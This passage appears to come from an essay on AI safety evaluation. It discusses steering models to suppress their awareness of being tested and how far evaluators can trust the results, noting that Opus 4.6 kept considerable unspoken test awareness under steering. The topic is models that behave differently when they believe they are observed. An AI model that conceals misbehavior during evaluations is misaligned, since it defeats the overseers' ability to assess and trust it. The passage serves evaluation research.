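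Researchers could estimate *a* with models like the one Hua and colleagues built, whose deployment behavior is known. To estimate *b*, they would need to apply the same steering to models known to behave well in deployment. Unrelated control vectors give a rougher idea of how easily steering of that strength produces misbehavior. Neither number is known yet for a frontier model. So much unspoken awareness survived the steering in Opus 4.6 that *a* may be low.

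Misbehavior under steering is therefore best treated as a lead. An evaluator can investigate it by reading the transcripts, building a more realistic test without steering, or searching real usage for milder forms of the same behavior. A false alarm wastes some time. Good behavior under steering deserves much less weight, especially when other readouts still detect awareness of a test.

An evaluator can discount a misleading result, but a developer who leaves an edit running in a deployed model can't rely on that defense, because the user has already received the answer. An expert is partly protected, because a radiologist who sees the prediction change for no good reason can ignore it and go back to the image.
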